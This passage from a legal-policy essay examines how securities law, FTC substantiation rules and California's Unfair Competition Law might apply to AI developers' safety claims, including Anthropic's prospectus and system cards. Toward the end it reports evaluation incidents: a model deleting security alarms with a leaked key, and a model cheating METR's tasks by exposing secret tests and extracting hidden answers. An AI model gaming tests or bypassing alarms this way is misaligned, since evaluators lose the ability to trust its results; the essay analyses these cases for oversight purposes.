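Investors in a newly listed company can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes the company liable if its registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They do not have to prove scienter and usually do not have to prove reliance. Even an honest and careful company is liable for a material error. Section 11 also covers required facts that the company left out, and SEC rules require a company to describe its material risks. Silence is therefore much less safe in a prospectus (the part of the registration statement that investors receive) than it is under Rule 10b-5.

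Damages could far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. An investor can recover up to the difference between the offering price and what the shares are later worth, minus any part of the drop that the company can show had other causes. If the 956 million shares that Anthropic sold at $83 became worthless because of a false statement in its registration statement, the damages could reach about $79 billion.

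Under Section 11, an investor must sue within three years of the offering and trace their shares to it, which gets harder once employees and early backers start selling theirs on the same market. Anyone who paid more than the $83 offering price is treated as having paid $83. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, so they could fall almost 15% from that close before anyone could recover damages under Section 11. To recover that loss, investors who bought at the higher price would need Rule 10b-5, which requires proof of scienter.

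Neither Section 11 nor the SEC's review amounts to an official check on safety claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. SEC staff do read drafts before a listing. They may ask a company to substantiate its business claims or say more about its risks, according to a National Law Review analysis of Anthropic's filing.

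Section 11 gives some private parties a reason to check safety claims. The banks that sell the shares and the directors who approve the filing are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably. For audited accounts, they can largely rely on the auditor. Safety claims have no equivalent, so the banks have to investigate them themselves. Anthropic's offering had 22 banks (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It is unclear how well a bank can assess a virology evaluation. If a testing organisation agreed to be named in the prospectus as an expert, it would be liable for its own part of the document, as an auditor is.

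### Forecasts and warnings

The 1995 statute gives forecasts special protection. A listed company is not liable to private plaintiffs for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, the plaintiff must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The protection covers financial projections and management's plans, including plans for products, but not statements about the present, such as a test result.

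The statute excludes initial public offerings, so it does not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic could still rely on a similar doctrine that courts developed before 1995, under which specific warnings can make an optimistic forecast harmless.

The October version of Anthropic's registration statement ran to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX had used 38 pages. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they pursue what their developers intend) "may decline as a result". After such warnings, an investor would find it hard to argue that the company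 had hidden the general danger. But the warnings contain no test results, and they would be equally true of a model that had nearly crossed a threshold and of one that was nowhere near it.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of AI, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Since this is a promise, it would be false when made only if he did not intend to keep it. An investor might compare it with the prospectus. After a close reading of the October filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Amodei's promise and the filing can both be true if he becomes confident quickly, and a court would probably find "confidence" too subjective to test.

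### One paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up research is a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress, whether it has observed the doubling or only expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus's paragraph on this subject.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to identify one until afterwards, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had reached what it called an uncertain finding that Mythos 5.2 had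 not met the threshold. The two findings are consistent because, as Zinner notes, the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

The first version had a legal weakness. In rulings against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, the appeals court that covers California held that a company's risk warning can mislead investors if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. If the October wording had stayed in, an investor could have argued on that basis that "may not identify" was misleading. Anthropic changed it within a week, before it had sold any shares to the public, and Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect.

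This looks like deterrence working as its supporters hope, since a company made a document more accurate without anyone having to sue. But SEC staff may have asked for the change, or Anthropic's own estimates may have moved. An outside check also came between the second and third versions. On 5 November METR, which had seen internal data and interviewed staff, published its estimate of the speed-up, and five days later Anthropic announced its determination. The dates do not prove that METR caused the change, but they make it hard to attribute the change to fear of liability alone.

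Suppose the wording of 10 November stayed in the final prospectus and an investor sued over it. The sentence states two facts, that Anthropic made the determination and that it relied on expectations instead of observations. It would be false if internal memos showed that current data had already established a doubling. The public evidence does not show this. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

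The sentence also contains an opinion about the future, so *Omnicare* applies. An investor would assume that Anthropic had made serious forecasts. It evidently had, since METR lists forecasts for future models among the information it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Omitting the figures makes the sentence misleading only if they conflict with it. For example, if the forecasts showed progress at four times the old pace, an investor could argue that reporting only that the company had met a twofold threshold was a half-truth.

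Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version gave the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures and thought the public version understated it. The public phrase was literally true, but it would also have been true if the factor were 1.1.

The investor would have most trouble proving materiality and loss. Faster research alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but shareholders may like it. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If Anthropic had understated the acceleration, news of the true pace might well have pushed the shares up. In that case nobody who bought them would have lost money, so nobody would have a claim for damages.

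A claim about safeguards has the opposite weakness. Investors would certainly care if the safeguards failed, but the wording makes the claim hard to disprove. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic told investors it had strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes "designed to block misuse". A programme designed to block misuse can still fail, so an investor would have to show that the design itself was a sham, as with Goldman's conflict procedures.

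### Four companies that misled people about physical danger

Securities law has dealt with false safety claims before, and some of the payments were large. The table gives the best-known cases.

| Company | Disaster | What the company had said | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy | Explosion at a West Virginia coal mine, 5 April 2010; 29 dead | Safety came first and its accident rates beat the industry average | $265 million to shareholders (agreed in 2013) |
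| BP | Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, 20 April 2010; 11 dead | The well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day | $525 million to the SEC (2012); $175 million to shareholders (2016) |
| Boeing | Two 737 MAX crashes, 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019; 346 dead | After the first crash, that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown | $200 million to the SEC, plus $1 million from its former chief executive (2022) |
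| Vale | Collapse of a mining-waste dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, 25 January 2019; 270 dead | All of its dams had certificates of stability | $55.9 million to the SEC (2023) |

In every case the disaster came before the lawsuit, though evidence of danger often existed much earlier. Federal inspectors had cited Massey's mine hundreds of times in the year before it exploded. But the share price had not yet fallen, and few people had a reason to compare the company's public claims with its internal records. Outsiders or employees sometimes expose a fraud without a disaster, as they did at Volkswagen and Theranos.

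Two of the four companies paid for statements they made after people had died. Both of BP's payments were over its figure for the leak. The company had internal estimates as high as 146,000 barrels a day, and government scientists later put the flow at between 53,000 and 62,000. Investors who had bought shares before the explosion complained instead that BP had exaggerated its progress on safety. A judge refused to let them sue as a class, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, and the court saw no common way to measure their losses. BP's earlier safety claims, which might have helped the crew if they had been accurate, therefore never led to a class settlement.

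Boeing made its statement between the two crashes. By then, an internal review had found that a piece of flight-control software posed a safety problem, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. The SEC charged Boeing and its chief executive with negligence, so it did not have to prove that they meant to deceive. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Massey is the closest case to a false safety statement made in advance, because investors could compare its reported accident rates with the records. The prosecution of its chief executive, Don Blankenship, was less successful. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety rules, a misdemeanour, and he served a year in prison. It acquitted him of the more serious charges of deceiving investors, which concerned a statement, issued after the explosion, that Massey did not "condone" violations and strove to comply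 at all times.

Vale's case is a warning for people who would rather rely on outside checks. Outside auditors certified its dams, and Vale reported those certificates to investors. The SEC alleged that Vale had given the auditors unreliable laboratory data, concealed information from them, and removed those who threatened to withhold a certificate. It also alleged that the company had known for years that the dam that collapsed did not meet international standards. An auditor is not an independent check if the company can replace it and control what it sees. The $55.9 million that Vale paid to the SEC was also small, about 1.4% of the more than $4 billion in market value it lost after the collapse.

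### Cases about inflated AI claims

The SEC has already brought cases over false statements about AI, but the best-known ones are about companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had claimed its drive-through ordering AI eliminated the need for human order-takers when most orders still needed them. The SEC did not fine Presto, citing its cooperation and poor finances. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he had claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was close to zero and contract workers completed the purchases by hand.

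Presto's and Nate's claims were easy to disprove once an investigator saw the records, because either software or a person had handled each order. Whether a model could help a terrorist is much harder to determine. Presto and Nate also overstated what their products could do, and investors lost out when they learned the truth. But a developer that hides a dangerous capability understates what its product can do, and investors may not mind.

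Private suits are becoming more common too. Cornerstone Research counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, according to Pao and colleagues, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023, though from a very low base. The count covers AI-related claims of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often investors sue over safety.

### When the public is at risk but the share price is not

Securities law protects people who buy and sell securities. Suppose a listed developer falsely claims that its model does not help people make a pathogen. If someone then uses the model to make one, a neighbour who is harmed but owns no shares cannot sue under Rule 10b-5. If the lie comes out before anyone is hurt, shareholders can recover only if the share price falls, and it may barely move if customers keep buying and officials do nothing.

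Even a costly fall in the share price may be too small to prove. Plaintiffs normally hire an economist to show that the price fell by more than chance would explain. If a company's shares typically move by about 3% a day, a fall has to exceed roughly 6% to pass the usual statistical test. For a developer worth $1 trillion, that is $60 billion, so a $20 billion loss when a lie is exposed might be indistinguishable from normal daily movement.

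When shareholders win, the company or its insurers pay, so part of the money comes from the company's current shareholders, some of whom are also receiving it. Accident victims have to bring their own claims under other laws. The SEC can act without proving a loss, but it still has to show that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

Whether a false safety statement is material can also depend on who owns the developer. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its Claude models, so a serious falsehood about their safety would probably be material to its shareholders. The same falsehood about Grok would have to matter to shareholders of SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, and one about Gemini would have to matter to shareholders of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. A developer inside a large, profitable group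 can therefore misstate the same danger more seriously before securities law treats the falsehood as material.

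## What must be proved under consumer-protection law?

Most people whom a false safety statement might mislead use the developer's models, or work for firms and hospitals that do, but own no shares in the developer. The main federal law protecting them is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anybody, or that anybody lost money. It can also win without proving a claim false, if it shows that the company had no good evidence when it made it.

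### The FTC's test for deception

The test comes from a letter to a congressional committee, in which the FTC (1983) summed up its earlier cases. The FTC must show that:

1. a company made a representation, left something out or followed a practice that is likely to mislead consumers;
2. those consumers were acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the matter is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or what they do with it.

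The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive people, so an honest mistake can count as deception. It also does not have to find anyone the company actually misled.

The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives a reasonable consumer, so an accurate caveat in the small print may not correct a false headline. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of consumers would read it that way. For example, a developer might announce in a launch post that its model "gives no meaningful help to weapon-makers" and explain on page 140 of the system card that it tested only the version that refuses such requests. That explanation would not necessarily keep the post from being deceptive.

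When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. For example, it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. This standard would help a developer whose system card is mainly for researchers and corporate security teams, because specialists read caveats and know how much a test result depends on elicitation.

Materiality is much easier to show than in a securities case. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to make a claim it thinks consumers don't care about. It presumes the same of claims that significantly involve health or safety. The company can rebut the presumption, but it must supply the evidence.

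The FTC is also stricter about opinions than the Supreme Court was in *Omnicare*. It will act against an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold, that misstates its basis, or that a reader reasonably takes as a statement of fact. It generally puts expert opinions in the last group, because ordinary people are entitled to rely on experts. Anthropic's judgement that a model falls short of the CB-2 threshold would be an expert opinion if the company addressed it to the general public. As in securities law, vague boasts that nobody takes seriously do not create liability.

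In its 1983 letter to Congress, the FTC reasoned much as Grossman did about claims that buyers can check. It said it hesitates to sue over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat custom has little reason to lie about them. Customers can easily judge a chatbot's writing style, but no ordinary customer will ever find out how useful it is to a terrorist, so this reason for restraint doesn't apply to claims about that risk.

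### The duty to have evidence first

The FTC established the duty of substantiation in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's sunburn remedy Un-Burn. It warned that advertising without a reasonable basis breaks the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article on the decision. The reasoning is that a seller who makes a factual claim about a product implies that he has grounds for it, so a seller without grounds misleads his customers about having them, even if the claim is true.

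If a developer says that its new model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent, the direct way to disprove the claim is to have a novice make one with the model's help, which nobody should try. The FTC can instead ask for the test behind the claim. If the developer never ran one, the FTC can prove its case without showing what the model can do.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on what it said. If a claim implies no particular level of support, the FTC assumes consumers expect the company to have a reasonable basis for it. The FTC decides what is reasonable by considering the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. For a claim about weapons that could kill thousands, the potential harm justifies requiring a lot of evidence, and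 a panel of specialists costs little compared with training the model. Expert opinion is the least helpful factor, because specialists in AI evaluation have few settled standards.

The rule is stricter for advertisers that use phrases such as "tests prove" or "studies show". The FTC expects them to have at least the level of support they advertise. The law professor Tushnet (2015) quotes a federal appeals court on the rule's two forms. An advertiser that makes a specific claim about its evidence must have exactly that evidence. An advertiser that says only that something is "medically proven" must have enough evidence to satisfy "the relevant scientific community" that the claim is true.

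System cards contain many claims about test results. Anthropic's reported virology score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 must be backed by a test run with that result. A claim such as "our testing shows that the model gives no meaningful help with pathogens" would need evidence that satisfies biosecurity specialists, which is a much higher standard.

*POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), decided by the D.C. Circuit, concerned advertisements that linked pomegranate products to benefits for heart disease and other illnesses. According to Quimbee's case summary, *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, the company sponsored three studies on heart disease between 2004 and 2006, then advertised the positive results of one without mentioning the contrary findings of the other two. The FTC did not need to run its own trial, because the contrary results were already in the company's files. The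 court upheld the finding of deception and allowed the FTC to require at least one randomized trial for any future claim about disease, but rejected a blanket requirement of two.

A developer that ran three evaluations for biological weapons and reported only the reassuring one would be in much the same position. The FTC could discover the omission more easily than shareholders could, because it can demand documents and testimony before it sues.

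The substantiation requirement partly fixes a weakness in Grossman's model, where a seller who never counted his apples can pass for one with nothing to hide. A developer breaks the law if it calls its model safe without having tested it. But a developer that neither tests its model nor makes a claim about it has nothing to substantiate. A developer can also narrow a claim to fit its evidence. The claim "We saw no sign of dangerous ability in our tests" requires only that the developer ran some tests and saw no such sign, unless the FTC can show that readers would take it to mean more.

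The duty is also easier to enforce when a company has no evidence than when its evidence is weak. Anthropic could support its CB-2 finding with its specialists' ratings, and it also published the contrary evidence. To win, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that experts would not consider this support reasonable, and the experts would probably disagree.

### Four cases about AI products

Regulators have already applied these rules to measurable claims about AI. The FTC brought three of the cases below, and the Texas Attorney General brought the one against Pieces Technologies under state consumer-protection law.

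| Company and product | Claim | Evidence against it | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text (2025) | 98% accuracy | Independent testing put accuracy on general text at 53%; the underlying model had learned mainly from academic writing | No unsupported accuracy claims; keep the evidence for claims; email customers about the case; report to the FTC |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition (2025) | Among the most accurate on the market; no racial or gender bias; trained on millions of faces | Outside the top 100 in a US government ranking; error rates varied by sex and region of birth; training images showed about 100,000 people | No misstatements of accuracy or bias; competent testing before any such claim |
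| Evolv, weapons scanners (2024) | Detects weapons and ignores harmless items | A student got a seven-inch knife past a school's scanner and stabbed another student; scanners stopped people over laptops and water bottles | No unsupported claims about detection; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital patients' records (2024) | "Severe" errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries | The Attorney General's investigation found the figure likely to be inaccurate | Explain what each published metric means and how the company calculates it, or hire an independent auditor |

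All four companies settled, so no court weighed the evidence. None paid a fine.

The regulators learned in different ways that the claims were doubtful. Workado's was the simplest to check, because anyone can run texts of known authorship through the detector and count the mistakes, and somebody outside the company had done so. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had tested IntelliVision's algorithms alongside its competitors' on the same photographs. The FTC could compare IntelliVision's performance claim with a public ranking, and its claim about training data with the company's own records.

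The evidence against Evolv's claims came from using the scanners. News reports described weapons that they had missed, and after the stabbing the school's scanner was set to a higher sensitivity, which made about half of its alarms false. As in the securities cases over the dam and the aircraft, the decisive evidence came after someone had been hurt.

The Pieces case is closest to a system card, because the company defined its own measure of dangerous errors, tested its own product and published the result. It is also the case in which outsiders learned least. Whether a mistake in a patient's summary is "severe" depends on the definition, and Texas never published a competing rate. Pieces denied breaking the law. Because Texas could not easily prove the company's error rate wrong, it settled for requiring Pieces to publish its definitions and methods or undergo an outside audit.

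In the cases against Workado and IntelliVision, independent testers had done much of the work before the FTC acted. The threat of liability does not replace such testers if enforcement depends on their results. The substantiation requirement reduces this dependence, because the FTC could have asked Workado to prove its 98% claim without independent test results. But the FTC first needed some reason to doubt the claim.

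The fines are missing because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of getting courts to make companies repay customers. The FTC can still obtain an order, usually for 20 years, and seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. In the inequality pF > G, F is therefore close to zero for a first lie, apart from legal costs and embarrassment.

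### Is a system card advertising?

Nobody has yet tested Section 5 on a system card. Section 5 covers more than advertisements, but the First Amendment makes it much harder for the government to punish false statements outside commercial speech, which broadly means speech that promotes a sale.

The FTC traditionally separates commercial speech from protected opinion using factors from a 1988 decision about the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, an approach it confirmed in an enforcement policy (FTC, 2016). Reynolds had published what looked like an opinion piece, which used a large study of heart disease to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint, ruling that the piece was protected opinion. The commissioners revived the complaint because a seller's account of the science about its own product can be commercial speech. They considered whether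 the text promoted demand, named a particular product, described the product's attributes, appeared as paid advertising and served an economic motive. The company eventually settled.

Most of those factors point towards treating a system card as commercial. A developer usually publishes one on the day it starts selling the model, and the card names the model and describes its qualities, including its safety. But the card is not a paid advertisement, contains no sales pitch, and often reports embarrassing results. A developer could argue that it is a scientific report that a state law now requires. That argument gets weaker once a salesperson sends the card to a bank's security team, or a launch post quotes its best numbers. The post would be advertising, and the FTC could demand the evidence for its claims.

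It probably doesn't matter that the report is free to read, because labels and company websites are also free and can still mislead people about something that is for sale. The link to commerce is weaker when a document describes models that the developer uses only internally. Section 5 fits that case badly because no customer chooses such a model, but SB 53 also covers false statements about catastrophic risk from those models.

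Businesses count as consumers under consumer-protection law. Evolv sold its scanners to schools, and Pieces sold its software to hospitals. A company that chooses a model because of its published figure for resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent) is an ordinary victim of deception if that figure is false.

Materiality is harder to show for a claim about biological weapons, because the customer is not the one in danger. A developer could argue that nobody chooses a coding assistant based on whether it would help a terrorist. But the FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. The 1983 letter cites a 1934 Supreme Court case about sellers who passed off one kind of pine as another, and adds that a fact can be material without affecting anybody's finances. For example, some people prefer tuna caught without killing dolphins, even though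 the fish is the same. If enough customers would avoid a model that helped people make pathogens, a false denial that it did so would be material, and a survey could show this. The FTC would start with a presumption that safety claims are material, although the developer could respond with its own survey.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

States have their own versions of Section 5, and California's is particularly important because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and each of these three words supports a separate claim.

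**Unlawful** practices are those that break some other law. The Unfair Competition Law makes that violation grounds for a separate claim with its own remedies. A false statement that violates SB 53 could therefore lead to a second claim, which either the Attorney General or a district attorney might bring. A developer would reply that only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53 and that SB 53 limits the fine. The counterargument is that these limits apply to SB 53's own penalty, and that SB 53 preserves other laws. No court has decided the question.

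**Unfair** is the vaguest term, and California's courts disagree about what it means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the practice. Others require a link to a policy that the legislature has declared, and others use the FTC's test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

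Under the Unfair Competition Law, **fraudulent** has a much broader meaning than in ordinary fraud, which requires that the speaker know the statement is false and that the victim rely on it. A prosecutor has to show only that the practice is likely to deceive members of the public. Even a true statement can be fraudulent if it leaves a false impression.

California has also taken a wide view of commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a campaigner sued Nike for denying, in press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials, that workers in its Asian factories suffered abuse. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely customers. A system card fits this description at least as well as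 a letter to a newspaper. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the question, and Nike then settled.

Prosecutors can collect up to $2,500 per violation. This is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but a court decides how to count violations and can treat every misleading communication as one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had charged $1,250 for each of several hundred thousand brochures and other communications, partly under a companion law on false advertising. To cancel the $200 million gain in the earlier hypothetical, a court would need to count 80,000 violations at the full rate. That is conceivable if the company emailed the false statement to every subscriber,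 but much less so if it posted one PDF on its website.

Customers can also sue, but since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In a fraud claim, this means showing that they relied on the statement. The California Supreme Court held in 2011 that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. By that reasoning, a subscriber who paid for a chatbot because of a false safety claim could ask for a refund, but someone who used the free version could not. Customers can recover what they paid but not damages for harm, so victims of an attack would have to sue under a different law.

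In 2003 a California appeals court ruled that a private plaintiff must prove an advertising claim false and cannot win by showing that the advertiser lacks proof. The Attorney General and local prosecutors, however, can demand in writing that a company advertising to Californians provide the facts behind its claims. SB 53 does not include this power. If a system card or a post that quotes it counts as advertising, this power could be the Attorney General's quickest way to get the test logs.

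### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that manipulate their systems' answers. A presidential order had told it to write the statement, largely to argue that some state AI laws conflict with Section 5. The statement, described in PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), concerns political slant more than danger. The FTC reasoned that AI companies market their systems as trying to give the best and most accurate answer, so a company that secretly trains its system to pursue another aim may deceive its users. Ordinary errors do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the other aim prominently, but a line in the terms of service is not enough.

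The proposal does not mention pathogens, but its reasoning could extend to safety claims. It derives a duty about product design from general marketing language, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". If calling Claude "accurate" commits Anthropic to building a system that aims at accuracy, calling it "safe" would presumably commit the company to some design duty too.

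The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objected to that step in its comments. It argued that general slogans are closer to puffery, that every major provider warns users that answers may be wrong, and that the FTC should pursue "concrete, material misrepresentations" in advertising and marketing. Developers' warnings about safety are even starker than those about accuracy. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, mentions existential risk. A customer who has read such a warning can hardly claim that the word "safe" promised no danger. The developer has much less room for this defence when the statement is a specific test result.

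The proposal could also apply to safety measures. Developers deliberately train models to refuse or limit some answers, and PPC Land points out that the FTC did not define where routine safety training ends and forbidden steering begins. A developer might make its model give vague replies about virus engineering without disclosing this, so that attackers cannot tell what it is withholding. A biologist with an innocent question would then get a worse answer than she expected, and by the FTC's logic the developer should have told her clearly. Open refusals would avoid the problem but show attackers where the limits are.

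The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) raised a constitutional objection, arguing that Section 5 covers what a company claims about its product but gives the FTC no power over what the product says. They approved of the cases against Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv because those cases concerned company claims. They also suggested that developers could use benchmarks to substantiate claims they already choose to make, though they cited reviews that found flaws in nearly every benchmark study examined. The groups therefore accept the part of the law that matters most for safety statements, but their doubts about benchmarks apply to the evidence a developer would offer.

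Their free-speech arguments could still help a developer accused of a false safety statement. ICLE stressed that non-commercial speech presumptively has full constitutional protection even when it is false. If a court classed a system card as a contribution to scientific debate, the developer could raise that protection against SB 53 as well as Section 5. Its case would be stronger for a chief executive's interview or essay, both of which SB 53 appears to cover.

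A policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency issues, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). Comments on this one had closed, but the FTC had not finalized it, when PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* appeared. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, so its priorities decide whether the duty of substantiation has any practical effect. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, as part of a White House policy against burdening AI innovation. The consumer-protection lawyer DiResta notes in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency still pursues companies for deceptive claims about what their AI can do. Pursuing a developer for understating what its AI can do would be a new kind of case.

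## Can a safety statement be false when the developer chose the test?

Most of the laws covered so far punish a statement only if someone can show that it was false or misleading. Presto's records were enough to show this about its drive-through system, but a frontier developer's main safety claims usually rest on a test that the developer chose, set up and graded. The same model can get a very different score with a different set-up, and both scores can be true.

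### The choices behind one number

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to show how many decisions a developer makes before it has a result to report.

The developer has to decide which version of the model to test, because a tester can mistake a refusal for ignorance. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, one earlier OpenAI model refused or held back 30% of the time, which lowered its score. OpenAI counts such answers as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the others right. It scores 75% under OpenAI's rule and 45% if the tester counts refusals as failures.

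A developer may also rely on tests of an older model. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Google first told the Midas Project, the watchdog group she writes for, that its tests of the older model still applied. Google later added that it had run further tests.

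Elicitation can change the score just as much. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on hacking challenges, it allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the model whenever it stopped without a solution. Without the restarts, Irregular would have recorded more failures. The tools available to the model also affect the score. OpenAI ran a test on laboratory protocols without web browsing so that the model couldn't find the answers online, but a real attacker would have web access.

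The number of attempts is easy to overlook. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. If its chance on each try is only 10%, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

"The model usually fails" and "the model will probably pass" can describe the same ability, depending on whether the model gets one attempt or several. The 81% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry without getting caught. OpenAI scored CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, on single attempts because it wanted to measure the model's consistency.

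The developer also decides what to do when a model breaks the rules of the test. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that it could not finish by the planned route. It then found a key accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alarms, and reached its target. After OpenAI closed the hole, the model failed, and OpenAI recorded a failure. That result is fair if the purpose is to test the planned route. But OpenAI described the trick as "realistic but unintended tradecraft", and a real intruder would use it too.

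Test scores mean little without a human baseline, and OpenAI used three kinds in one system card. On laboratory protocols it gave both the median expert's score, 42%, and the experts' consensus score, 54%, and all of its models fell below both. On virology it used the median expert, and on a set of unpublished procedures, the expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 48% on the protocols test would have beaten the median expert but scored below the consensus, and its developer could truthfully report either comparison.

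Finally, somebody has to set the threshold. OpenAI treats a model as having "High" hacking ability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and it uses test scores as evidence. It concluded that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to qualify. That model had scored 87% on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, and OpenAI treated it as High. If this test decided the matter, the threshold was somewhere between those two scores. But OpenAI had run only 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, because of technical problems. Depending on how GPT-5.3-Codex would have done on the other six, its score on the full benchmark could have been anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5%.

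None of this suggests bad faith. Several of OpenAI's choices made its model look more dangerous, and it applied the High safeguards against misuse without being certain the model needed them. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could have made the opposite choices and still reported every number accurately.

### 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes by itself half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). On one task the model hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer.

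METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when METR discarded the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

A hypothetical example shows why the rule matters. A model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times.

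| What the tester does with the five cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Discards them | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Counts them as successes | 8 of 10, or 80% |

The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. The model's horizon is therefore shorter than 20 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

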